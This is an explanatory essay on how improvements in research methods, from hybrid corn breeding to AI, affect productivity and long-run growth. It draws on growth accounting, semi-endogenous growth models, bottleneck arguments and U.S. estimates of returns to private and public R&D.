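# How Research Tools and Methods Affect Productivity and Long-Run Economic Growth

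## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A research technology is any instrument, material, dataset, program or procedure that people use to produce new knowledge. Examples include microscopes, gene sequencers, statistical tests and plant-breeding techniques. Research technologies interest economists because a better way of doing research can make many later inventions cheaper or quicker to reach, while an ordinary invention improves one product or process. Some economists conclude that improvements in research methods are worth more than ordinary inventions. Leaders of AI companies now make a similar argument, that AI will do much of its good by speeding up science. The economists' standard example comes from farming.

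### Hybrid corn

Early in the twentieth century, American plant scientists worked out a new way to breed corn. The breeder fertilizes corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and discards the weak ones. The surviving inbred lines still grow poorly and yield less than ordinary corn, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigor, and some of the crosses outperform the varieties the breeder started with. G. H. Shull proposed this method in 1908. But the seed had to form on one of the feeble inbred parents, so it was scarce, expensive and often the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald F. Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, got around this problem with the double cross, which crosses two hybrids so that the seed grows on a vigorous plant.

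Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a doctoral dissertation in economics at the University of Chicago, told this history and asked why some states adopted the new seed so much later than others. In Iowa, hybrids rose from 6 percent of corn acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. Parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10 percent until after 1948, according to Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. For years southern farmers had no good hybrid to plant, so their late adoption need not mean they were cautious. A hybrid suits a particular length of growing season, and the Southeast had its own insects and diseases. The dissertation called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to use the method again to develop a hybrid for each area.

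The version published in *Econometrica* separated the question of when usable hybrids reached a district from the question of how fast farmers there then planted them. Griliches attributed much of the difference in arrival dates to profit. Seed companies went first to the places with the densest market for seed, and most southern experiment stations produced little of importance before the mid-1940s. A method of invention brings benefits only where someone does the further work of applying it, so much of the South gained nothing from hybrid breeding for years after it had transformed farming in Iowa.

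Griliches (1958), in *Research Costs and Social Returns*, estimated a social return of about 40 percent a year on the money spent on hybrid corn research, counting benefits to everyone and not just to those who paid for it. Diamond (2004), in *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*, describes this as one of the first such calculations for any research. The 40 percent is an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a project's discounted benefits equal its discounted costs. Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2020), in *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*, point out that Griliches had doubts about this measure, though many economists adopted it. Hybrid corn was also a famous success, so its return is a poor guide to the return on research in general. The figure covers the whole research effort and does not show how much of the return came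 from the double cross and how much from the years of local breeding that followed.

The phrase is older than the dissertation. In "The Nineteenth Century", a chapter of *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of that century. He meant organized, professional research as a whole, a much broader idea than a breeding technique. He saw it above all in the German technological schools and universities, where progress "did not have to wait for the occasional genius". Later writers use the phrase both for a single laboratory technique and for an entire system of research, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. The sense that matters most for economists is closer to Griliches's, in which an invention of a method of invention is an innovation that makes further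 innovation cheaper or faster.

### Measuring productivity

Economists usually judge the effect of new methods on growth by productivity. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more machines, buildings and computers to work with, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same labor and capital produce more than before. The name for the latter is total factor productivity, or TFP: the part of output that measured labor and capital do not explain. Growth accounting, in the form Robert Solow gave it in 1957, splits measured growth between these sources. For output per hour the formula is short:

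growth of output per hour = TFP growth + (capital share × growth of capital per hour)

The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of capital. It serves as the weight because, in competitive markets, it measures how strongly output responds to a small increase in capital. Suppose output per hour grows 2 percent in a year, capital per hour grows 3 percent, and the capital share is one third. Capital deepening then accounts for one third of 3 percent, or 1 percentage point. The remaining percentage point is TFP growth.

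Economists don't observe TFP directly. They calculate it as what remains after the subtraction, so they also call it the residual. It includes the effects of better technology, but also measurement errors, economies of scale and changes in how well firms run their operations. Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, recalled being uncomfortable with large residuals, even when colleagues "fudged" the issue by renaming them technical change. Solow's model also didn't explain where technical change comes from. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts that Solow recognized it might respond to economic forces but set its growth rate from outside the model. Rising TFP is therefore consistent with better research methods but doesn't prove that methods improved.

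The connection is easier to see on a corn farm. Griliches reported that hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than older varieties. If a farmer switched seed and kept the same land, hours and machinery, most of that gain, less the extra cost of the seed, would count as higher TFP. The gain would happen only once, because after every field had the new seed, yields would rise again only if breeders developed a better variety.

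### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

That one-time gain raises the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate, and much of the argument about research tools depends on this distinction. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example in *Generative AI at the crossroads*. Productivity grows faster while people are adopting the light bulb. Once everyone has it, output per hour stays higher than it would have been, but its growth falls back to the old rate.

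In a hypothetical economy, output per hour starts at 100 and normally grows 2 percent a year. A new technology could raise growth to 3 percent for ten years, after which growth returns to 2 percent, or it could raise growth to 3 percent permanently.

| | No new technology | Higher level (3% for ten years, then 2%) | Higher growth rate (3% throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 122 | 134 | 134 |
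| After 50 years | 269 | 297 | 438 |
| After 100 years | 724 | 799 | 1,922 |

The two cases are identical for the first decade, but after a century one economy produces more than twice as much per hour as the other. A few good years of productivity data, however reliable, are therefore not enough to determine which path an economy is on.

Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with two kinds of technology whose effects last longer. The dynamo stands for general purpose technologies, which spread widely and prompt people to invent things that use them. These technologies also keep improving, which starts the cycle again. The microscope stands for inventions of methods of invention, which make research and development more efficient. In these terms, a single corn hybrid is a light bulb and the technique for breeding hybrids is a microscope.

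In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, the peer-reviewed successor to that working paper, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) sort research tools by whether they improve observation, analysis, communication or the organization of research. They find possible uses in all four categories for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. For example, it can fill in missing parts of a telescope image or draft a grant application, though they leave open whether the drafting saves time once someone has checked it. They conclude that generative AI looks like both a dynamo and a microscope, and they call the evidence suggestive. The evidence on research includes a rise in AI patents, heavy use of the Claude models by programmers and scientists, and about 60 public companies a quarter mentioning AI in connection with research from 2023 on. Those figures are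 good evidence that researchers have adopted the tools, but they don't measure how much more the researchers discover.

Baily and colleagues also say that inventions of this kind bring a sustained increase in productivity growth. That claim needs an extra assumption about the idea production function, the equation that relates the flow of new ideas to research inputs and the existing stock of ideas. If a new tool makes research permanently twice as productive, growth might stay higher indefinitely or might drift back, depending on the form of that equation. Baily and colleagues caution that the gains may be slow to arrive, since the productivity surge that economists credit to information technology came some fifty years after the basic advances of the 1940s. They also caution that if the boost from earlier machine learning is now fading, generative AI has to replace it before growth rises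 at all.

### Deep learning as a method of invention

The case for AI as a research tool predates chatbots. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) make it for deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They ask how many fields can use a research tool, and whether it merely makes existing research cheaper or changes the "playbook", their word for how researchers go about a problem. An improved material for one step of drug research may only cut costs. The Oncomouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, changed the playbook of biomedicine but is of no obvious use to an aerospace engineer. Optical lenses changed the playbook in many fields, because microscopes and telescopes let people see things they never could before.

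Cockburn and colleagues put deep learning in the same category as lenses. Much research consists of classifying things and predicting how experiments will turn out, so a method that does both cheaply could be useful almost anywhere. Their opening example is Atomwise, a company that trained neural networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active so that chemists could test fewer of them. They expected much less from robotics, which they saw mainly as a way to automate production, and from symbolic systems, an older branch of AI whose progress seemed to them to have stalled.

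Their data support part of this. In papers and patents from 1990 to 2015, they found a marked shift after 2009 toward applied work on learning algorithms, as one would expect if researchers in many fields were adopting a general tool. The larger claim, that the tool would change how discovery works, rested in 2018 on analogy and early promise, and they noted that no drug found this way had yet reached the market. They add that inventors of research tools often capture only a small part of the tools' value, because most of the benefit goes to people who later use them for purposes the inventors could not foresee. Markets may therefore supply too few such tools, even very valuable ones.

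### Three claims that often run together

The modest claim is that better tools raise research productivity, which economists define as the number of new ideas per unit of research effort. Researchers can test this in a single field if they define what counts as an idea and what counts as effort. Possible measures include plant varieties bred per year, papers per scientist and drugs approved per dollar, which may not rise or fall together.

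The growth claim is that better tools drive long-run economic growth, which requires more than the modest claim. The additional ideas must be useful, people must put them into practice, and the effect must not fade as the light bulb's did. For example, a program that doubles the number of promising drug candidates raises research output on one measure, but it may add very little to the supply of new medicines if clinical trials can handle no more candidates than before. Economists call a slow step like these trials a bottleneck.

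The priority claim is that speeding up science is therefore the most valuable thing AI can do. Even if better research tools are the main source of long-run growth, AI could still do more good in another way, such as by taking over ordinary work or making existing medical care cheaper. Ranking these uses requires comparing them and deciding how much weight to give benefits that mostly don't show up in output per hour, such as extra years of healthy life.

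Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to stating the priority claim outright in his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, where he suggested that faster scientific progress may matter more than anything else advanced AI does. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the television program *60 Minutes* the same year that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. He was forecasting what AI could achieve and did not rank its effects by importance.

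Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the most detailed version of the claim. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up, and called the result the "compressed 21st century". The prediction assumes "powerful AI", which both that essay and *The Adolescence of Technology* define as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. One argument for the prediction is that a tiny number of researchers make the important discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, though repeated success can also reflect better laboratories and more money. Amodei was also "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year".

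Amodei also asked readers to picture AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do" and not as a method of data analysis. A microscope makes each biologist more productive, but a virtual biologist adds to the number of biologists. Hybrid corn is a precedent for tools like the microscope. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the supply of researchers can grow as fast as people can build computers.

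## What growth models predict when research methods improve

How long the benefits of a better research tool last depends on the form of the idea production function. A simple version has four terms:

growth rate of A = q × S × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually measure A by TFP and treat a new idea as a percentage improvement in productivity. S is research effort, such as the number of scientists and engineers, and q is the quality of their methods. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. When β is zero, a given research effort produces the same percentage improvement however much people have already discovered. When β is 3, an economy whose A has risen by 10 percent needs about 33 percent more research effort to keep growing at the same rate, because 1.1 cubed is 1.33.

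*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) uses nearly the same equation, but without a separate term for methods and with an exponent on research effort to allow for duplication. Two teams may pursue the same discovery, so doubling the number of researchers may less than double the number of discoveries. The examples below omit this exponent.

A is a total, not an amount per person, because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million office workers need a million computers, as Jones puts it, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. A modest number of researchers can therefore raise the income of a whole economy.

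In this equation, research productivity (percentage growth in A per unit of research effort) equals q × A^(−β). Better methods raise it and the accumulation of ideas lowers it, so it can fall for decades while methods steadily improve, if ideas get harder to find faster than methods get better.

The equation also multiplies q by S, so doubling either has the same effect. It makes no difference here whether AI raises q, as a microscope does, or S, as Amodei's "virtual biologist" would. The effect depends on how large the increase is and whether it continues.

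### Romer's model and Jones's revision

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero. Each discovery helps later researchers just enough to keep percentage growth steady, and the growth rate is q × S. Romer chose this form largely for convenience and regarded it as an open empirical question whether research opportunities were running out.

As Charles Jones (1998) explains in *Growth*, the model implies that if a fixed share of people work in research, the number of researchers grows with the population, and the growth rate of income per person should keep rising. That didn't happen in the twentieth century. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already argued that the prediction was inconsistent with the record of industrialized economies and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. In the notation used here, his version lets β be greater than zero.

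Long-run growth then follows in two steps. For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant. Growth in q and S pushes it up, while growth in A pulls it down β times as fast as A grows. These forces balance when

β × growth of A = growth of q + growth of S

and dividing by β gives

long-run growth of A = (growth of q + growth of S) / β

If methods stay the same, research effort grows 3 percent a year, and β is 3, then A grows 1 percent a year. In the formula, long-run growth depends on the growth rates of q and S, not their levels. A one-time doubling of a country's research workforce will therefore speed up growth for a while but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged.

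In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on something outside it. In Jones's version, that is population growth, because the share of people who work in research cannot rise forever. If population and research methods stay constant, exponential growth eventually stops.

Several economists, including Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, tried to keep Romer's conclusion without the acceleration. In their models, a larger population makes more kinds of product, so the extra researchers spread out and the number working on each product stays the same. Growth per product then holds steady, and a better research method raises it permanently. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows approximately in proportion to the population and β is approximately zero within each product line.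 Growth accelerates again if the number of products grows more slowly than the population. If it grows faster, research on each product dwindles, and long-run growth again depends on population.

Jones concluded in 1998 that only measurement could settle which model was right. His 2021 survey puts β at roughly 3 for the U.S. economy and about 0.2 for computer chips. Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers measure ideas and effort.

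### What a single doubling does

Suppose a new instrument doubles q at once and research methods don't change again. Before it arrived, TFP was growing 1 percent a year. In the Romer case, research effort is constant, while in the Jones case β is 3 and effort grows 3 percent a year, the rate needed for 1 percent TFP growth.

| Years after q doubles | TFP growth, β = 0 | A compared with no doubling, β = 0 | TFP growth, β = 3 | A compared with no doubling, β = 3 |
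|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | same | 2% | same |
| 10 | 2% | 11% higher | 1.6% | 8% higher |
| 23 | 2% | 26% higher | 1.3% | 14% higher |
| 50 | 2% | 65% higher | 1.1% | 21% higher |
| 100 | 2% | 172% higher | 1.0% | 25% higher |
| Long run | 2% | no limit | 1% | 26% higher |

Growth jumps from 1 to 2 percent in both cases, and it stays there if β is zero. If β is 3, researchers make the easier discoveries sooner with the instrument, and the ones that remain are harder. After 23 years A is 14 percent above the path it would have followed, which makes further progress about 50 percent harder (1.14 cubed is about 1.5), and growth has fallen to 1.3 percent. Once A is 26 percent above its old path, ideas are twice as hard to find as they would have been (1.26 cubed is about 2), so the better instrument only offsets the greater difficulty and growth is back to 1 percent.

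The 26 percent gain from the instrument is still large, equal to about 23 years of growth at 1 percent a year.

The eventual gain is very sensitive to β. Doubling q eventually multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 2 when β = 1 and 32 when β = 0.2, the value Jones gives for chips. A "level effect" can therefore be very large in a field where ideas get harder to find only slowly, although a chip with 32 times as many transistors does not make the economy 32 times as productive.

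The two cases are hard to tell apart for the first decade because, even after ten years, their accumulated productivity differs by only 3 percentage points, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide.

### Methods that keep improving

Now suppose that methods improve 3 percent every year instead of doubling once. Research effort still grows 3 percent a year and β is still 3. The long-run formula gives growth of (3 + 3) / 3, or 2 percent a year, up from 1 percent. The extra percentage point lasts as long as methods keep improving at this rate.

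Steady improvement in research methods raises growth gradually, to about 1.3 percent after ten years and more than 1.5 percent after 18. The one-time doubling gives faster growth for the first 16 years and slower growth from then on.

If q grows by 3 percent a year, it doubles about every 23 years. So, at least when β is above zero, better research tools permanently raise growth only if new ones keep arriving, each raising q by as large a proportion as the last.

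There is some reason to doubt that methods can improve this way indefinitely. Jones considers a similar question about whether better-educated researchers could replace additional ones. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, giving everyone 20 years of school raises researchers' productivity by a fixed amount, and growth eventually returns to its original rate. Education could sustain growth only if people learned in direct proportion to what they already knew, so that a student whose parents had twice the education learned twice as much per hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. Research methods would need a comparable property to sustain growth. They may have it, since computers helped engineers design better computers for decades, but improvements in methods could also get harder to find, as other ideas do.

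Methods also improved throughout the period from which economists estimate β. If q grew 1 percent a year while effort grew 3 percent and TFP grew 1 percent, the correct β is (1 + 3) / 1, or 4. An economist who ignored the improvement in methods would estimate 3. The trend growth rate already includes the effects of past tools such as microscopes, gene sequencers and computers, so AI raises growth above that trend only if it improves methods faster than those tools did.

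### Choosing which ideas to combine

The equation uses a single number, β, for how hard ideas are to find, but doesn't explain how people find them. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models that process on plant breeding, with new ideas coming from crosses between old ones. Thomas Edison, for instance, developed domestic electric lighting by combining the light bulb with the idea of the pipe network that delivered gas to houses.

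On this view, the raw material for invention does not run out. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs and a thousand can form 499,500, so ten times as many ideas give about a hundred times as many pairs, without counting combinations of three or more. But most pairs are no good, and somebody has to work out which ones are. Weitzman's main conclusion was that growth is limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to process them into usable form. If so, more hypotheses alone would add little, just as more drug candidates add little when others are already waiting for clinical trials.

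A program that picked the right hypotheses, by contrast, would raise the share of tests that succeed. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) presents a growth model in which AI helps researchers predict which combinations are worth pursuing. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 molecules a year out of 10,000 candidates, and 1 percent of the candidates work. Picking at random, it finds about one a year. If a program ranks the candidates well enough that ten of the top 100 work, the laboratory finds ten with the same staff and equipment, a tenfold increase in q in the notation above. Further improvements in ranking can raise q by at most another factor of ten, because the laboratory still runs only 100 tests.

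That limit suggests that better prediction alone produces a temporary burst of growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe the model's result similarly, saying that AI speeds up growth during the economy's transition from one long-run path to another.

The value of better prediction also depends on how researchers test their ideas. In the conference slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) contrasts drugs and computer chips, whose testing involves physical processes, with software, where a program can go through almost every stage thousands of times on a computer.

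*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how AI affects whether firms combine ideas that are close together or far apart. In the model, combinations of distant ideas succeed less often but bring larger improvements when they do. AI makes every combination easier, especially the distant ones. At low levels of automation, this can lead firms to try combining more distant ideas.

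But AI also helps firms' competitors. A firm with a successful invention earns monopoly profits until someone else's invention displaces it, which happens sooner when everyone invents faster. A distant combination also gives rivals more to build on. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of the research, the prospect of quick replacement outweighs the technical advantage, and firms go back to small, safe improvements.

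Smaller steps need not slow growth. In the model, average growth is the number of innovations per year times the size of a typical step, so four improvements of 1 percent add about as much growth as one of 4 percent. In the simulations, growth sometimes keeps rising as the steps get smaller, and sometimes falls because they shrink too fast. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms can choose steps smaller than is best for society.

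The result depends on the assumption about rivals. If distant combinations opened no more opportunities than nearby ones, more automation would always lead firms to try more distant combinations. Bazzichi and colleagues discuss two models by Joshua Gans that give the opposite sequence. In these models, AI fills gaps between known results. Weak AI draws scientists toward incremental work, and only very capable AI makes them more adventurous. Neither sequence is a forecast, but both show that a tool can change what people choose to research as well as how fast they do it.

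### Why slow steps limit the gain

The model of distant ideas also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between AI's tasks and human tasks, which measures how easily one can replace the other, equals one. This assumption matters a great deal because enough progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on the rest only if the elasticity is one or higher.

To see how this works, divide research into tasks that machines speed up and tasks that people continue to do at the old pace. Let F be the output of the machine tasks and H the output of the human tasks, both equal to 1 at the start. Let s be the initial share of the machine tasks and σ the elasticity of substitution. A standard way to combine them is

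research output = [s × F^ρ + (1 − s) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Research output here takes the place of q × S in the idea production function. If σ is less than one, ρ is negative. As F grows without limit, F^ρ shrinks to zero and the machine tasks drop out of the formula. With H still at 1, what remains is

maximum research output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ)

Suppose machines do half the tasks, so s is one half. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the maximum is 2. At 0.75, ρ is −1/3 and the maximum is 2 cubed, or 8. At an elasticity of one, the formula becomes the square root of F × H, which has no maximum. There is also no maximum when the elasticity is above one.

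| Speed-up of the machine half | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 8 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The 0.5 case corresponds to Amdahl's law in computing. If a program spends half its running time on one step, even making that step instantaneous only halves the total running time. At 0.5, most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up, which raises research output to 1.8 times its original level. A thousandfold speed-up raises it to only 2.0 times.

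In a chapter first circulated in 2017, Aghion and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in research. They took it from William Baumol's work on the "cost disease", in which the parts of an economy that improve slowly come to dominate its costs and its growth. They wrote that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

They also give a reason to expect an elasticity below one. If it were above one, machines could replace researchers entirely, and accumulating more equipment would produce explosive growth even without further automation. That has not happened. This is fair evidence about the equipment researchers have used so far, but weaker evidence about machines that might do things no earlier equipment could. Direct estimates of how well equipment replaces research labor are few and inconsistent.

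### How much of research AI has to take over

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, one of Charles Jones's co-authors on the 2017 paper, applies the same argument to a laboratory or firm with a fixed budget. His ceilings are higher than the ones above because the laboratory can move money between tasks. When half of its spending goes to tasks that become practically free, it can spend the savings on the slow tasks and double the human input there. This doubles the ceilings for a half share, to 4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 16 at 0.75.

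Most of Jones's examples use an elasticity of 0.5 and assume that machines and other non-labor inputs initially make up one third of research spending. If all those inputs became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But even an infinitely productive computer wouldn't make particle accelerators, buildings or chemicals infinitely productive. If AI performs only half of the non-labor tasks, the maximum speedup falls to 1.44 times.

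Automating tasks that people do now has a much larger effect. Infinitely capable machines would produce at most a fourfold speed-up if they took over a quarter of current human research tasks, and at most a 225-fold speed-up if they took over nine tenths. Even such machines would need to take over about half of the human tasks to produce a tenfold speed-up, the size Amodei predicted for biology. If machines took over 80 percent, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach tenfold. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them, and that a data center full of geniuses would fall short of tenfold if more than half of the human tasks had to happen outside a computer.

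The reliability of these numbers depends on the elasticity. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields that put the typical value near 0.5, but they come from differences among the people on research teams, not from differences in machines. He also points out that inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) similarly observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

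These comparisons are strong evidence against an elasticity well above one, but weaker evidence about AI, since a regression program does one task and AI may do many. Researchers can also reorganize their work around tasks that have become easier, for example by replacing some laboratory tests with simulations, which would raise the elasticity over time. Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and possibly modest gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work.

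Large gains in some fields may not produce a large gain for the whole economy. If software starts improving ten times as fast but construction doesn't, construction takes a growing share of spending and slows average growth. Jones calls this a double bottleneck because slow steps limit progress within each field, and the slowest fields then limit growth across the economy.

### From faster research to lasting growth

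These ceilings apply to the initial jump in the rate of progress. Later progress depends on β. If half of all research tasks become infinitely fast, with an elasticity of 0.5 and human input on the rest fixed, research output doubles once. This is the same as the single doubling of q described earlier, so with β at 3 it leaves A 26 percent higher and long-run growth unchanged. An eightfold jump would double A. Jones's extreme case of a 225-fold jump would multiply A by about six, an enormous but one-time gain.

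Jones points out that much smaller accelerations would matter too. Productivity growth of 2.6 percent a year for 150 years would raise living standards 50-fold, while 1.8 percent would raise them about 15-fold. But when β is well above zero, a single improvement in research methods cannot sustain a higher growth rate for 150 years.

Automation can have the same effect as steady growth in q if it keeps spreading. Aghion and colleagues analyze a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the number of human tasks eventually quadruples research output, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and there are half as many slow tasks limiting output. Automating 1.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year is therefore equivalent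 to 3 percent annual growth in q once machines are plentiful, and with β at 3 that adds one percentage point to growth. After a century, people would still do about 22 percent of their original tasks.

When machines do every task, no slow human step limits growth. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then accelerate so fast that, in theory, income becomes infinite in a finite time. Their example requires β below one. In the same equations, where people still make all the goods, a β of 3 prevents this explosion even with fully automated research, because each round of discoveries makes the next one harder by more than the extra machines can offset. If machines made the goods as well, capital would grow faster and the explosion could return. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which growth can explode even under partial automation, despite bottlenecks,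 provided that machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

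## How much growth comes from research, and how much research comes from equipment

The amount that better research methods can add to growth depends partly on how much growth comes from research. The usual starting point is Robert Solow's 1957 paper "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function". U.S. output per hour roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow calculated that growth in capital per hour worked accounted for about one eighth of the increase, and he attributed the residual seven eighths to technical change. He was not the first to find a large residual, and *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* cites a version of the finding from 1937.

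Solow's seven eighths includes more than the contribution of science and invention. He counted even improvements in education as technical change, and some of the residual has little to do with new knowledge. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) cites an estimate that about half of U.S. TFP growth from 1997 to 2015 came from sales shifting toward firms with high prices relative to their costs. Such a shift can make better use of existing labor and capital without any new invention. The paper also notes that TFP in Canada and Italy has stagnated for decades at a time. Italian firms presumably still learned new things in those years.

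The residual also leaves out part of research's contribution to growth. U.S. statisticians now treat spending on research and development (R&D) as investment, like spending on factories, so some of its benefits appear under capital deepening.

### Private research in the official accounts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divides growth in output per hour among capital deepening, TFP and changes in the makeup of the workforce, such as more schooling. It also estimates how much of TFP growth comes from private research. The table shows its figures for private business outside farming, in percentage points a year. The parts do not always add up to the total because of rounding.

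| Period | Output per hour | Capital deepening | Workforce makeup | TFP | Private research (part of TFP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1987–2024 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Private research accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.9 points of TFP growth since 1987. This covers only spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to other firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the return to the firm that paid for the research separately, as income from an asset the firm owns (*Contribution of Research and Development (R&D)*). The Bureau includes this return in capital deepening and puts it at 0.1 points a year. The index behind that number rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 102.3 in 2024, or nearly 0.15 points a year, according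 to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

To estimate spillovers, the Bureau adds up past private R&D spending, adjusted for inflation, allows for a lag before the research takes effect, and subtracts an amount each year for knowledge that goes out of date. Spillovers have no market price because nobody pays for them, so the Bureau has to use an estimate of their return from another source.

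The estimated contribution barely changes from period to period, although TFP growth in 2000–2007 was more than double that in 2007–2019. Most of the slowdown may have had other causes. But the estimate is based on a total of decades of research spending, which changes slowly whatever happens in laboratories, and in which a dollar spent on the double cross counts as much as a dollar spent on a failed breeding program. The method is therefore poorly suited to detecting an improvement in how people do research.

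### Public research

The Bureau's figure excludes research that governments pay for. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimated the effect of that research without assuming a return in advance. They reviewed all the significant changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five U.S. agencies, including the Defense Department, NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept those that were largely unexpected and did not seem to be responses to the economy, then tracked productivity for up to 15 years afterward.

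After nondefense research budgets increased, business TFP rose slowly, and the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. When the increase raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 percent, TFP eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. Some of that gain probably came from construction, because state and local governments also built more schools, universities and roads. After allowing for this, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1 percent increase in the nondefense research stock raises output by about 0.06 percent. The stock has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so that increase costs 0.039 percent of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives a return of about 150 percent a year, and their own estimates range from 140 to 210 percent.

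They conclude that nondefense public research accounts for at least a fifth of business TFP growth since World War II. This estimate includes spillovers to any American business, however indirect, but excludes benefits to other countries. It also excludes the value of longer and healthier lives, except where they raise business productivity, which is a large omission for NIH-funded research. The results for defense research were inconclusive. Military secrecy may limit its spillovers, or they may take longer than 15 years to appear.

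Most of the extra nondefense money went to NASA, so the estimate depends heavily on the space program. Business research and public infrastructure also grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s. Fieldhouse and Mertens adjust for other influences, but it is hard to be sure that they removed them all. They cite a 2024 study by Arnaud Dyèvre that used patents to link federally funded research to individual firms and reached a similar conclusion. Dyèvre attributes about a third of the postwar slowdown in TFP growth to declining government research spending.

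### A fifth or a third

By these two estimates, public research adds about 0.2 points (a fifth of 0.9), and spillovers from private research add another 0.2. Together they account for roughly 0.4 of the 2.0 points of annual growth in output per hour, or a fifth. The research group Epoch AI used similar figures, 0.4 of 1.9 points, in its argument about where most of AI's value will come from. The total is approximate because the two estimates cover different periods and use different measures of TFP. They also overlap, because public research prompts some private research.

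A fifth is probably too low, mainly because some capital deepening results from research. Suppose engineers find a way for a factory to produce more with the same machines and workers. Each machine now earns more than it costs to finance, so the owner buys more machines until the return falls back to normal. Growth accounting records the new machines as capital deepening, although the owner would not have bought them without the discovery.

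Over long periods, capital tends to grow about as fast as output. If it does, the growth of capital per hour in the accounting formula equals the growth of output per hour, and the formula becomes

growth of output per hour = TFP growth / (1 − capital share)

With a capital share of one third, each point of TFP growth eventually produces 1.5 points of growth in output per hour. If we credit research with the capital it induces, its contribution rises from 0.4 to 0.6 points, or nearly a third of the total. If the firms' own returns of 0.15 points also count, the contribution is about 0.8 points, or 40 percent.

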